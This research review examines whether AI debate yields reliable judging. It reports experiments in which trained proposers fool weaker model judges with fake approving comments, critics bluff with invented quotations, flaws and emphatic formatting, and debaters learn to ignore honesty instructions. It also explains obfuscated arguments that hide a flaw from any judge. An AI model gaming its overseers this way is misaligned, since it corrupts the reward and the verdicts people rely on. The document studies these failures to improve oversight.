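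Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had written that this kind of exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Haosen Wang asked whether it depends on the gap in ability between the two or only on the judge. The gap in the judge's favour is wider for the smaller model with the 3B judge than for the larger model with the 7B judge, so if the gap were what mattered, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. But by about step 26, the smaller model was fooling the 3B judge on half of the wrong answers the judge had once rejected, compared with step 90 for the 7B judge. This counts against the gap as the main explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to settle it, and nearly all of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged.

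How far the exploitation eventually went was easier to predict. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end (correlation −0.69). Lyu and colleagues found that the more accurate grader was the more vulnerable one, but the difference is probably in the kind of mistake. Skill at spotting ordinary errors should help against fluent wrong solutions, which contain such errors, but it needn't help against a stray symbol. Judge size wasn't a dependable guide. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, models learned to fool some on about 37% of the wrong answers those judges had once rejected, and others on about 85%.

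### Judges that penalise hedging or discount style

A judge can also mark answers down for a cue. Some language models do this to hedging without being told to. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases expressing certainty or doubt, and more heavily for doubt. An answer with an accurate "probably" would therefore score lower than the same answer without it. These judges are now old, and newer ones may be less biased.

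*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples from automated hiring. One candidate, asked how they handle feedback from teammates, says they try to take it constructively and learn from it. Llama 3.1-8B scored this 1, citing a lack of detail. The larger Llama 3.3-70B gave a 2 to an answer about resolving conflicts that also began with "I try to". The researchers attribute the low scores to the tentative phrasing. That may be right, but the answers are also short and rather general, as the judges noted, so these examples alone don't show how much the hedging lowered the scores.

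A debater trained against such a judge would presumably learn to drop its hedges, including the accurate ones.

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge about the bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, researchers at Capital One warned three judge models that a particular cue might sway them. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts without and with the warning.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
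|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly jargon and fabricated citations | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Professional formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 94.4 | 76.4 → 75.4 |

The warning helped a lot against false authority and a little against confidence. It didn't help with formatting or length, where results got slightly worse, by five cases or fewer out of 500. Asking the judge to review its verdict for bias after giving it worked more consistently. This improved 20 of the 21 results across seven kinds of bias, and raised Gemma's score on length from 76.4% to 91.6%.

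The review worked less well against fabricated citations. Of the 106 cases Claude got wrong at first, the advance warning corrected 62 and the review only 28. Typically, Claude noticed during the review that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

These gains don't show how much the correction harms honest answers. In the tests for authority, confidence and formatting, the wrong answer always has the cue and the right answer never does. A judge that ignored the question and picked whichever answer sounded less sure would get every confidence case right. If, for example, the surer answer were right 60% of the time outside the test, that judge would be right only 40% of the time, and every honest debater with good reason to be confident would lose to a hedging opponent. The test can't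 distinguish a judge that has learned to ignore confidence from one that has learned to penalise it, which would give debaters a new style to imitate. Adding pairs in which the right answer is the confident one would distinguish them.

A general instruction can also worsen a particular judge's bias. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers in the test by Soumik, and an instruction to be wary of length might strengthen that preference. The same instruction might also make a judge less able to recognise when an answer is longer because it is complete.

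Soumik's corrections had mixed results. On a general benchmark, only five combinations of judge and correction produced statistically significant gains, of 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points. On a harder set built to mislead judges, a standard correction, showing the two answers in both orders, significantly reduced the accuracy of three of the five judges. It was meant to remove bias towards an answer's position, which was already 0.04 or less, while the judges' bias towards a style of answer ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

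### Human liars who know the criteria

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people, using the case of a liar who learns which features are on an interviewer's list for judging whether a statement is credible.

One such list is Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which psychologists developed to assess children's testimony. It credits a statement for features that are supposedly hard to invent, such as reported conversation, unusual details, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting. The assessor scores all of these features by how the story sounds, without checking whether any of it is true. Not all of them are presentation cues, though, since inventing a conversation adds false claims to the story.

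In *Will the truth come out?* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2002), children and undergraduates told the truth or lied about an incident in which somebody wiped a blackboard. The researchers had taught some of them several of the criteria beforehand. Truth tellers scored higher than liars only when the liars had not learned the criteria.

The same researchers repeated the procedure with 180 people in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*. For the truth tellers, someone really did interrupt a board game and wipe formulas off the blackboard. The liars had to pretend that this had happened, and both groups could earn a small reward by convincing an interviewer. About half of the participants got light coaching, which was advice to give plenty of detail. The others also rehearsed their stories with an experimenter, who told them to report what people had said, describe feelings,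 include something unexpected and admit to forgetting small things. This took less than ten minutes. (The youngest children learned only three of the criteria, and the coaching didn't raise their scores.)

With light coaching, truth tellers scored an average of 6.50 out of 15 and liars 5.80, a statistically significant gap. With heavy coaching, the gap was not significant, and the published averages suggest it was about 0.4 points. Coaching also raised the truth tellers' scores, much as honest debaters would also adopt a cue that wins. But the change in the gap was not significant, so the follow-up only weakly supports the earlier result.

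Vrij and colleagues also scored these interviews with reality monitoring, a method they hadn't mentioned to the participants. It credits sights, sounds, places and times, and treats reasoning such as "I must have had my coat on" as a sign of invention. Truth tellers outscored liars by 1.30 points out of 5 after light coaching and by 0.65 after heavy coaching. Both differences were significant, so the method stayed informative. The gap was half as large after heavy coaching, probably because liars who rehearse dialogue and descriptions meet some of the criteria in both methods. Keeping a cue secret may therefore protect it only partly when debaters train on similar cues.

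*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) reports that using a language model to rewrite false stories reduced both human and machine detection to chance, but only when the rewriting targeted the cues the particular judge relied on.

Telling liars the criteria had a different effect when the criteria concerned checkable details. A liar needs details to sound truthful, but each checkable one could expose the lie. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. They told half of the participants in advance that they would check whether the details could be verified. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to include more checkable details, which made the lies easier to detect.

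Among those who received the warning, truth tellers gave an average of 17.86 checkable details and liars 7.04. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, recalculated these figures and then repeated that part of the experiment with 72 people. The liars stole and copied an exam, while the truth tellers went about their usual business on campus. All then wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual. Coders counted a detail as checkable if, for example, it involved an identifiable witness, a card payment or a place with a security camera.

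Truth tellers again gave more checkable details, but the difference was less than half as large, at 0.49 standard deviations instead of 1.14. The replication also matters because at least one of the method's three creators had co-authored all 13 earlier published studies of it. But Verschuere and colleagues warned everyone, so they didn't test whether the warning itself helps.

In both experiments, counting all the details, checkable or not, separated truth tellers from liars better than counting only the checkable ones. In the replication, that difference was 0.80 standard deviations. So it isn't clear that checkability was what distinguished the two groups. The total might work less well if liars knew they were being judged on it, since anyone can add details that nobody can check, but neither experiment tested this.

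The coders also counted details that somebody could have checked, but they didn't check them. The liars held back such details because they expected an investigation, and each wrote only one statement. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts would learn whether anyone checks, and could invent witnesses freely if nobody did. Checking isn't always enough either. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns interviewers that confirming that a named person exists doesn't prove that the person was at the event.

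## Whether an opponent cancels the effect of a cue

When a model answers alone, nobody argues back, so the model keeps earning rewards for using a cue that sways the judge. In a debate, an opponent can respond. If the opponent can cancel the effect of the cue, even a biased judge could supply a useful reward.

An opponent could cancel the effect of a cue by matching it. If a judge gives extra credit for confidence, two equally confident debaters get the same credit, and the judge has to decide on something else. This is how accuracy returned to 65% in the earlier worked example. Matching works even if the judge never notices the bias, but only if both debaters can use the cue equally well. An opponent could also expose the cue, for example by telling the judge that a confident paragraph contains no evidence. This works only if the judge listens, and it leaves the opponent fewer words for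 evidence.

An opponent's presence is enough to cancel some biases. Consultants argue without an opponent, and they argue for the correct answer only half of the time. Before Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. A judge can't agree with both sides of a debate, so this tendency favours neither side.

Matching is harder in a proposer-critic debate because the two speeches have different purposes. A confident solution makes the judge more likely to accept the solution, and a confident critique makes the judge more likely to reject it, but the two effects needn't be equally strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones when nobody uses the cue. If the critic's emphatic tone lowers both figures by 20 points, the judge accepts 60% and 10%. The judge now rejects twice as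 many correct solutions, but a correct solution keeps its 50-point advantage over a wrong one, so training still pushes the proposer towards correct answers. If the tone instead lowers acceptance to 5% of correct solutions and no wrong ones, that advantage shrinks to five points. A critic's rhetoric can therefore make the verdicts much worse without stopping the proposer from improving.

### When the opponent cannot respond

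The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, from October 2026, shows how far a cue can move people when the opponent neither matches nor exposes it. The researchers built 68 debates from four stories, with one ordinary debate per story and 16 versions of it in which one side used a persuasive tactic. For these versions, they regenerated that side's arguments and rebuttals but left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent was therefore rebutting the original speech and couldn't mention the jargon or padding that the reader had just seen.

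The overall shift towards the rewritten side was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness, and none was statistically significant. All these figures are probably too high, because the researchers had selected rewrites that swayed model judges.

So simply reading an opposing case did not cancel the effect of these tactics. This does not establish the claim in the paper's title that cognitive biases compromise debate, because Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depended on an opponent who replies to what the other side said.

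The 88 participants who correctly identified the rewritten side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This hints that noticing a tactic might weaken its effect on people, in which case an opponent could help by pointing it out. However, participants were asked about bias only after they had voted, and people who have just rejected a side may be more likely to call it manipulative.

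An opponent can't match some advantages, such as speaking first. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so this gap might partly reflect which stories were easier.

A better test would let the opponent read the rewritten speech before replying. Researchers could tell some opponents to copy the style and others to point it out, then compare each group's shift with the 8.6 points.

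### Training with and without a critic

Opponents could respond in the mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them by itself. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

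The researchers trained the proposer on the judge's verdicts, once alone and once with a critic. They also trained it on the true answers, as an approximate ceiling. In the two set-ups with a judge, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed close to the peak |
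| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, but this is only two percentage points. The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

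The results after the peak matter more, because designers can't see when accuracy has peaked on questions where nobody knows the answer, so they can't stop at the right moment. Without an opponent, the judge's verdicts became steadily worse at separating correct solutions from wrong ones, even as the proposer's reward kept rising. With a critic, the verdicts stayed about equally informative for much longer.

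The proposer that trained alone learned to write approving comments in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Throughout training, the judge had instructions to "ignore persuasive language".

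One of these solutions is for a problem about nine numbered letters that a boss adds to a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and letter 8 is done by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumes that the secretary types letter 9 first after lunch. Each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, so the proposer gets 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might bring it after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. The proposer follows its wrong answer with several lines in which an imaginary critic and judge find no errors, and the real judge accepts 128.

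With a real critic, these habits did not develop, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. Presumably an invented endorsement is less convincing next to a real objection. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often persuaded the judge. In one transcript, the proposer minimises an expression by using the lowest value that a condition seems to allow. The critic objects that no three positive numbers can produce that value, and the judge works through the algebra and agrees. Exposure worked here as its supporters hope, though the critic exposed a mathematical error rather than a style of presentation.

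The critic also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Slower training might explain part of the judge's resilience. The researchers made each update four times smaller in the debate runs to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so it had less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses. To check whether the players were still learning, the researchers matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later critics. The proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic at about 25%, with no sign of the two cycling through strategies. Accuracy didn't fall afterwards, so slow training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

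In a preliminary experiment, the judge saw two solutions by the same model and rewarded whichever it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when it answered alone, even though either solution could match the other's style. This may be because matching cancels a cue only once both solutions have equal amounts of it. Until then, a side-by-side comparison rewards whichever solution has slightly more, and the next round of training starts from that higher level.

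### What a word limit does

All of the successful debate runs had a limit on critiques. In earlier runs without one, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic was supposed to protect the judge but exploited it instead, which they now think is the probable result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

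The proposer could also write at length, but the critic had an advantage because it could read the solution and adapt its critique to it, while the proposer had to prepare for every possible critique.

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which they enforced by instruction and by a penalty that grew with the excess. Telling the judge to discount length, by contrast, leaves the judge to resist the bias unaided. With a limit, the judge is still biased, but a critic can gain no more from the bias than the word limit allows. The limit is meant to make all critiques similar in length, so that the judge can't use length to choose between them and no critic can win by writing more.

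The word limit didn't remove the judge's other biases, and training reinforced whatever still worked within it. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. The blog post describes critiques in capital letters claiming a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The competition had shifted to another cue, much as models switched to another pattern when Lyu and colleagues blocked the one they were exploiting. But the new cue was weaker, and the proposer's accuracy stayed stable at every limit, including 150 words. For training, a designer may only need to remove the cues strong enough to decide most debates.

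A program could also remove bold type and capitals from a critique before the judge reads it, with almost no loss of content. Words such as "irrefutable" would be harder to deal with, because a critic sometimes has good reason to use them.

A critic may need several paragraphs to explain a subtle error, and Kenton and colleagues worry that their word limits suppressed some useful critiques. Their results show little sign of this, since training went much the same way with a 50-word limit as with a 150-word limit. But a critic can often explain an error in a contest problem in one sentence. A flaw in a long proof or a large program might take more, and debate is meant for tasks like those.

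### Critics that bluff

Most of the critics had instructions to be honest. The standard prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, despite the prompt, because every concession lowered its reward. It behaved just like a critic with instructions to find the strongest case against every solution.

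The same thing happened with a proposer prompted to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. After about a fifth of the training it had learned to disregard the prompt, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Instructions therefore seem to determine only a model's initial behavior. A debater instructed to argue plainly would presumably also learn to disregard the instruction if emphatic critiques kept winning.

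Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about a dishonest critic. They compare it to a lawyer who has to argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. Users see only the proposer's first answer, so a lie by the critic does no harm if the proposer still learns to answer correctly.

A judge can support this arrangement by checking the critic's claims. In one transcript, the proposer correctly solves a logarithm problem, but the critic claims that the proposer's handling of a special case is contradictory. The judge checks that case and rejects the objection.

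The arrangement looked worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and added bold type and capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable than the standard judge's, though still more reliable than with no critic.

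When the proposer was given a third speech for rebuttal, the weakened judge's verdicts held up better, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had under the standard judge with a critique alone. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues suggest that its verdicts were already holding up, which left little to improve.

But the proposer's rebuttals also used bold and capitals and made accusations against the critic. They matched the critic's style while answering its claims, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The judge did pay more attention to mathematical detail after a rebuttal, which suggests that the answers mattered and not just the style. Repeating the experiment with plain text in every speech would show how much the answers mattered.

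Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to defeat the proposer with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse during training. The problems were easier, and the starting model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues restricted its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why only one of the judges resisted exploitation.

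The earlier example with invented numbers shows how a proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse. Something similar happened when the DeepMind researchers instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it, yet the proposer improved about as much as usual. There must be a limit to this, since accuracy collapsed in the runs without a word limit, where the critic won nearly everything.

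A critic that can tell whether a solution is right may also have trouble convincing the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so fairly well, but those rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its verdict. Either problem would weaken the case for relying on an opponent to expose empty arguments, because the opponent can spot one and still fail to convince the judge.

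### Whether the critic has to adapt

Perhaps a critic doesn't need training. In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies AI debate, imitated the effect of training by generating many speeches and selecting those that scored highest with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then apply strong selection to the proposer, the critic or both, and measure how this affected the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

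The 28 questions were programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming tasks gave solutions that the judge approved more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect and reduced overfitting to the judge on the Lean proofs. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by 20 percentage points even without a critic.

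Selecting the most persuasive critiques gave almost no benefit over using unselected ones. A rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. On the programming tasks and puzzles, debate also beat a proposer that could think at similar length before answering, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. On the proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate.

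This seems to contradict the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with a critic that did not train alongside the proposer did no better than runs without a critic. The difference might be that choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions applies much less pressure than training does. During long training, a fixed critic is in effect part of a fixed judge, and the proposer has time to learn what both overlook.

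Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't teach a model a style that works on every question. Such a style is the main worry about presentation cues. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while solving a problem takes more specific knowledge.

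Arcadia's critics had little room to compete on tone. The researchers prompted every critic to attack the solution and never concede or hedge, so they all sounded sure. The researchers also say their method is too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics. A follow-up comment on their post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than finding the single most damaging critique.

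When stronger critiques did help on the programming tasks, it was usually because they contained a numerical counterexample. Rhetoric doesn't seem able to replace such content, but a precise figure can persuade a judge who doesn't check the calculation, just as a confident tone can. In one published example, the task is to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point on a branching path. In the simplest disputed case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. The proposer's formula gives 6 steps, and the winning critique says the correct answer is 4. The answer is actually 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other end. The judge put the probability that the solution was correct at 59% after a weaker critique and at zero after this one. The critic was right that the formula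 fails, but its own number was wrong, and the judge accepted it with complete confidence.

### Comparison or refutation

In 2024 experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, having an opponent seems to have helped mostly by letting the judge compare the two sides. Irving and colleagues had expected opponents to help mainly by refuting each other. Arnesen's team trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories, with a judge that could see only the debaters' quotes. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not raise it.

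Averaged over training, the judge's accuracy rose with each thing that the researchers added:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate with rebuttals was only two points better than two consultants judged together. Even that difference may not be due to rebuttal, because the debaters, unlike the consultants, had trained against an opponent. Verdicts were also as accurate after one round of debate, in which nobody could reply, as after two.

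This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that a judge comparing two solutions is easier to exploit. But Arnesen and colleagues introduced the comparison only after the consultants had finished training, so training could not adapt the consultants to it. Their two speakers also defended different answers, one of which was always correct. Two solutions from the same proposer can both be wrong, in which case the judge can choose between them only by their presentation.

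Training with an opponent changed how the models argued. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants, who had no opponent, became more repetitive, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so repetition is less effective when an opponent is presenting evidence.

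GPT-4o, which neither group had trained against, also judged the speeches. Across stages of training, win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Consultants had apparently learned what worked on the training judge in particular, while debaters had learned something that worked on both. The debaters' success with both judges need not have come from good evidence, since both were OpenAI models and may well have rewarded the same irrelevant features. A person, or a model from another company, would have been a more independent check.

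The four-point rise in accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Better evidence would raise accuracy, but so would both debaters learning the judge's favourite style, if differences in style had misled the judge before training.

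## Whether quotes and cross-examination hold up under training

One way to test whether a judge responds to evidence or to style is to remove one of them. Khan and colleagues did this in 2024 with debates about science-fiction stories. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read the story, but a program marked each quote as verified or unverified. In different versions, the debaters could submit only quotes, only arguments in their own words, or both. Compared with having both, the judge was much more accurate with quotes alone and less accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to the wrong side finding it easier to lie.

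So the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Some of that prose was presumably false statements about the story, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tone or length. But it supports the view that judges should rely on what they can verify and give little weight to the rest.

### What quotes added when the text was hidden

The main experiment used quotes and arguments together. The table gives the judges' accuracy with the question alone, with one consultant, and with a debate.

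| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, with quotes | 54% | 78% |
| A debate, with quotes | 76% | 88% |

Some of this gain comes simply from seeing parts of the story. A judge who knows nothing about it will do better after reading excerpts, even if the only guide is a consultant who defends the wrong answer half of the time. This accounts for 18 of the 28 points that separate debate from guessing for human judges, but only 6 of 28 for the model judge.

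An opponent also supplies information, because it can quote passages that the other side left out. The version without quotes removed both the story's exact words and the labels, so it doesn't show how much the checking itself contributed. Keeping the quotes and hiding the labels would test that better.

The consultants are more of a problem for the strong claim about content checks. They used the same quotation program as the debaters. Khan and colleagues made both more persuasive by generating up to 32 drafts of an argument and keeping the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The program could still catch an invented sentence, but there was no opponent to quote what the consultant had left out. Human judges most often misjudged a consultancy because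 they failed to get the key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

An opponent also has to find the right quotes. When people misjudged a debate, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotes. This may also be why Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between GPT-4 models did not help judges, although debates between humans had helped them under similar rules.

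Khan and colleagues selected drafts but did not train their debaters. Arnesen and colleagues did train theirs, and their judge became more accurate, but all of their debaters could quote the story. A direct test of the strong claim would need to train one group of debaters with verified quotes and another without, and nobody seems to have done this.

Even if a program checks quotes perfectly, the judge still has to use the results. Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes treated unverified quotes as true despite their instructions.

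### When the judge does not check

The value of checking is easier to study when the judge can see everything. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in reading tasks shrinks once the judge can read the passage, so part of the advantage must have come from retrieving evidence. In their own 2026 experiments, the judge saw the whole task and the proposed solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce the exact target grid. The proposer either defended its solution alone or faced a critic that could agree with it.

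The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything gets a poor score, even if most of the solutions are correct. They also reviewed transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
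|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. The judge didn't have to be able to solve the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight by itself.

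Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat its objections as claims to verify. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, where judges checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's view instead. When the judge saw only the critic's first speech, the fall was steeper, to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B.

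*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes how a judge assessed the same program with and without a critic. The programming task asks for a tree with *n* points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, drew up a table of checks and accepted the program. In the other case, the critic pointed out that the smallest total for three points is 5, so the program would fail to reject an impossible request for a total of 3. The judge traced this example and rejected the program.

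In the other case, the proposer's program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks, but the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that the program didn't contain. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence. A judge can easily write such a table without checking anything, so the appearance of care is also a presentation cue that can mislead whoever audits the judge.

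These cases show that a content check protects a judge only if the judge carries it out. The overall scores are weaker evidence for this. There were only five pairings, and since the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so careful checking might not have raised the score. In the first three, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well.

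Copying works when the critic is trying to be right. It would go badly wrong with a critic that trains on the judge's verdicts. Take a critic that has found no real flaw. Say that it earns 0 if it concedes, 1 if it invents a flaw that the judge believes, and −*p* if the judge catches the invention. If the judge checks a share *v* of objections and always catches an invention when it checks, inventing a flaw earns (1 − *v*) − *vp* on average. It therefore pays whenever

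*p* < (1 − *v*)/*v*.

The penalty needed to make bluffing worse than conceding, on average, falls from about 2.3 when the judge checks 30% of objections to about 0.12 when it checks 90%. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic whose objection failed presumably scored about the same as one that conceded, because the judge accepted the solution either way. Without an extra penalty, bluffing is better than conceding unless the judge catches every bluff, and the critics in those runs did almost stop conceding. However, a penalty might also discourage an honest critic from raising a subtle objection if it expected the judge to mistake the objection for a bluff.

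### True evidence for a false answer

A judge can carry out every check and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a debater claims that a ship sailed on Wednesday and quotes three documents. The log contains the words "Departure Wednesday", the captain signed the crew list on Wednesday, and the owner paid the harbour fee on Wednesday. Fog kept the ship from sailing until Thursday, but all three quotes are real, so the opponent has no false quote to challenge.

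This is a particular problem for debates that narrow to a single claim, because the opponent has to pick one and each of them is true. To deal with it, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's follow-up later in 2020, added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The opponent can then dispute the inference from the three documents instead of the documents themselves. But no program can settle which answer is better. The judge has to weigh the evidence as a whole, and a confident summary could influence the result.

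Debaters may also learn to steer towards questions that the judge gets wrong, just as they can pick quotes that the judge misreads. A long debate could end on many different questions, and a trained debater with some control over where it ends will prefer questions where the judge's mistake favours its side. Researchers can see where trained debates end and could ask experts to spend much longer on a sample of those final questions, though on the hardest topics even the experts may not know the answers.

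One proposed fix is to assume that the judge makes a limited number of mistakes in unknown places. The critic may overrule the judge on, say, 1% of questions. An argument that depends on one doubtful answer would then fail, and the proposer can win only with an argument that holds up whichever 1% of the answers the critic overrules.

It is hard to choose which set of questions the 1% should be taken from. If the set is all the questions people ordinarily ask, a critic could use its whole 1% on the topic of the debate and overrule every relevant answer, including the correct ones. If the set is only the questions on which trained debates end, 1% may be far too little, because debaters have learned that the judge is weak on those questions.

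### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far the opponent has known what was wrong with the dishonest case. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by building what they call an obfuscated argument, which is so large that neither side can locate the flaw.

A simple illustration uses a very large number that is known to have smaller factors, although nobody can find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some value *X* and that there is none above it. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't always tell which, because it could then use that knowledge to find the factors.

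A judge might recognise this trick, so Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement *F*. It picks another statement *A* with about a 50% chance of being true, and claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. In formal logic, "*A* implies *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Because *F* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but a debater who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't say which one.

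The dishonest debater then splits both claims in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and all but one are true. A judge who checks ten at random will find the false one about 1% of the time. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that any given step has roughly a 0.1% chance of being false.

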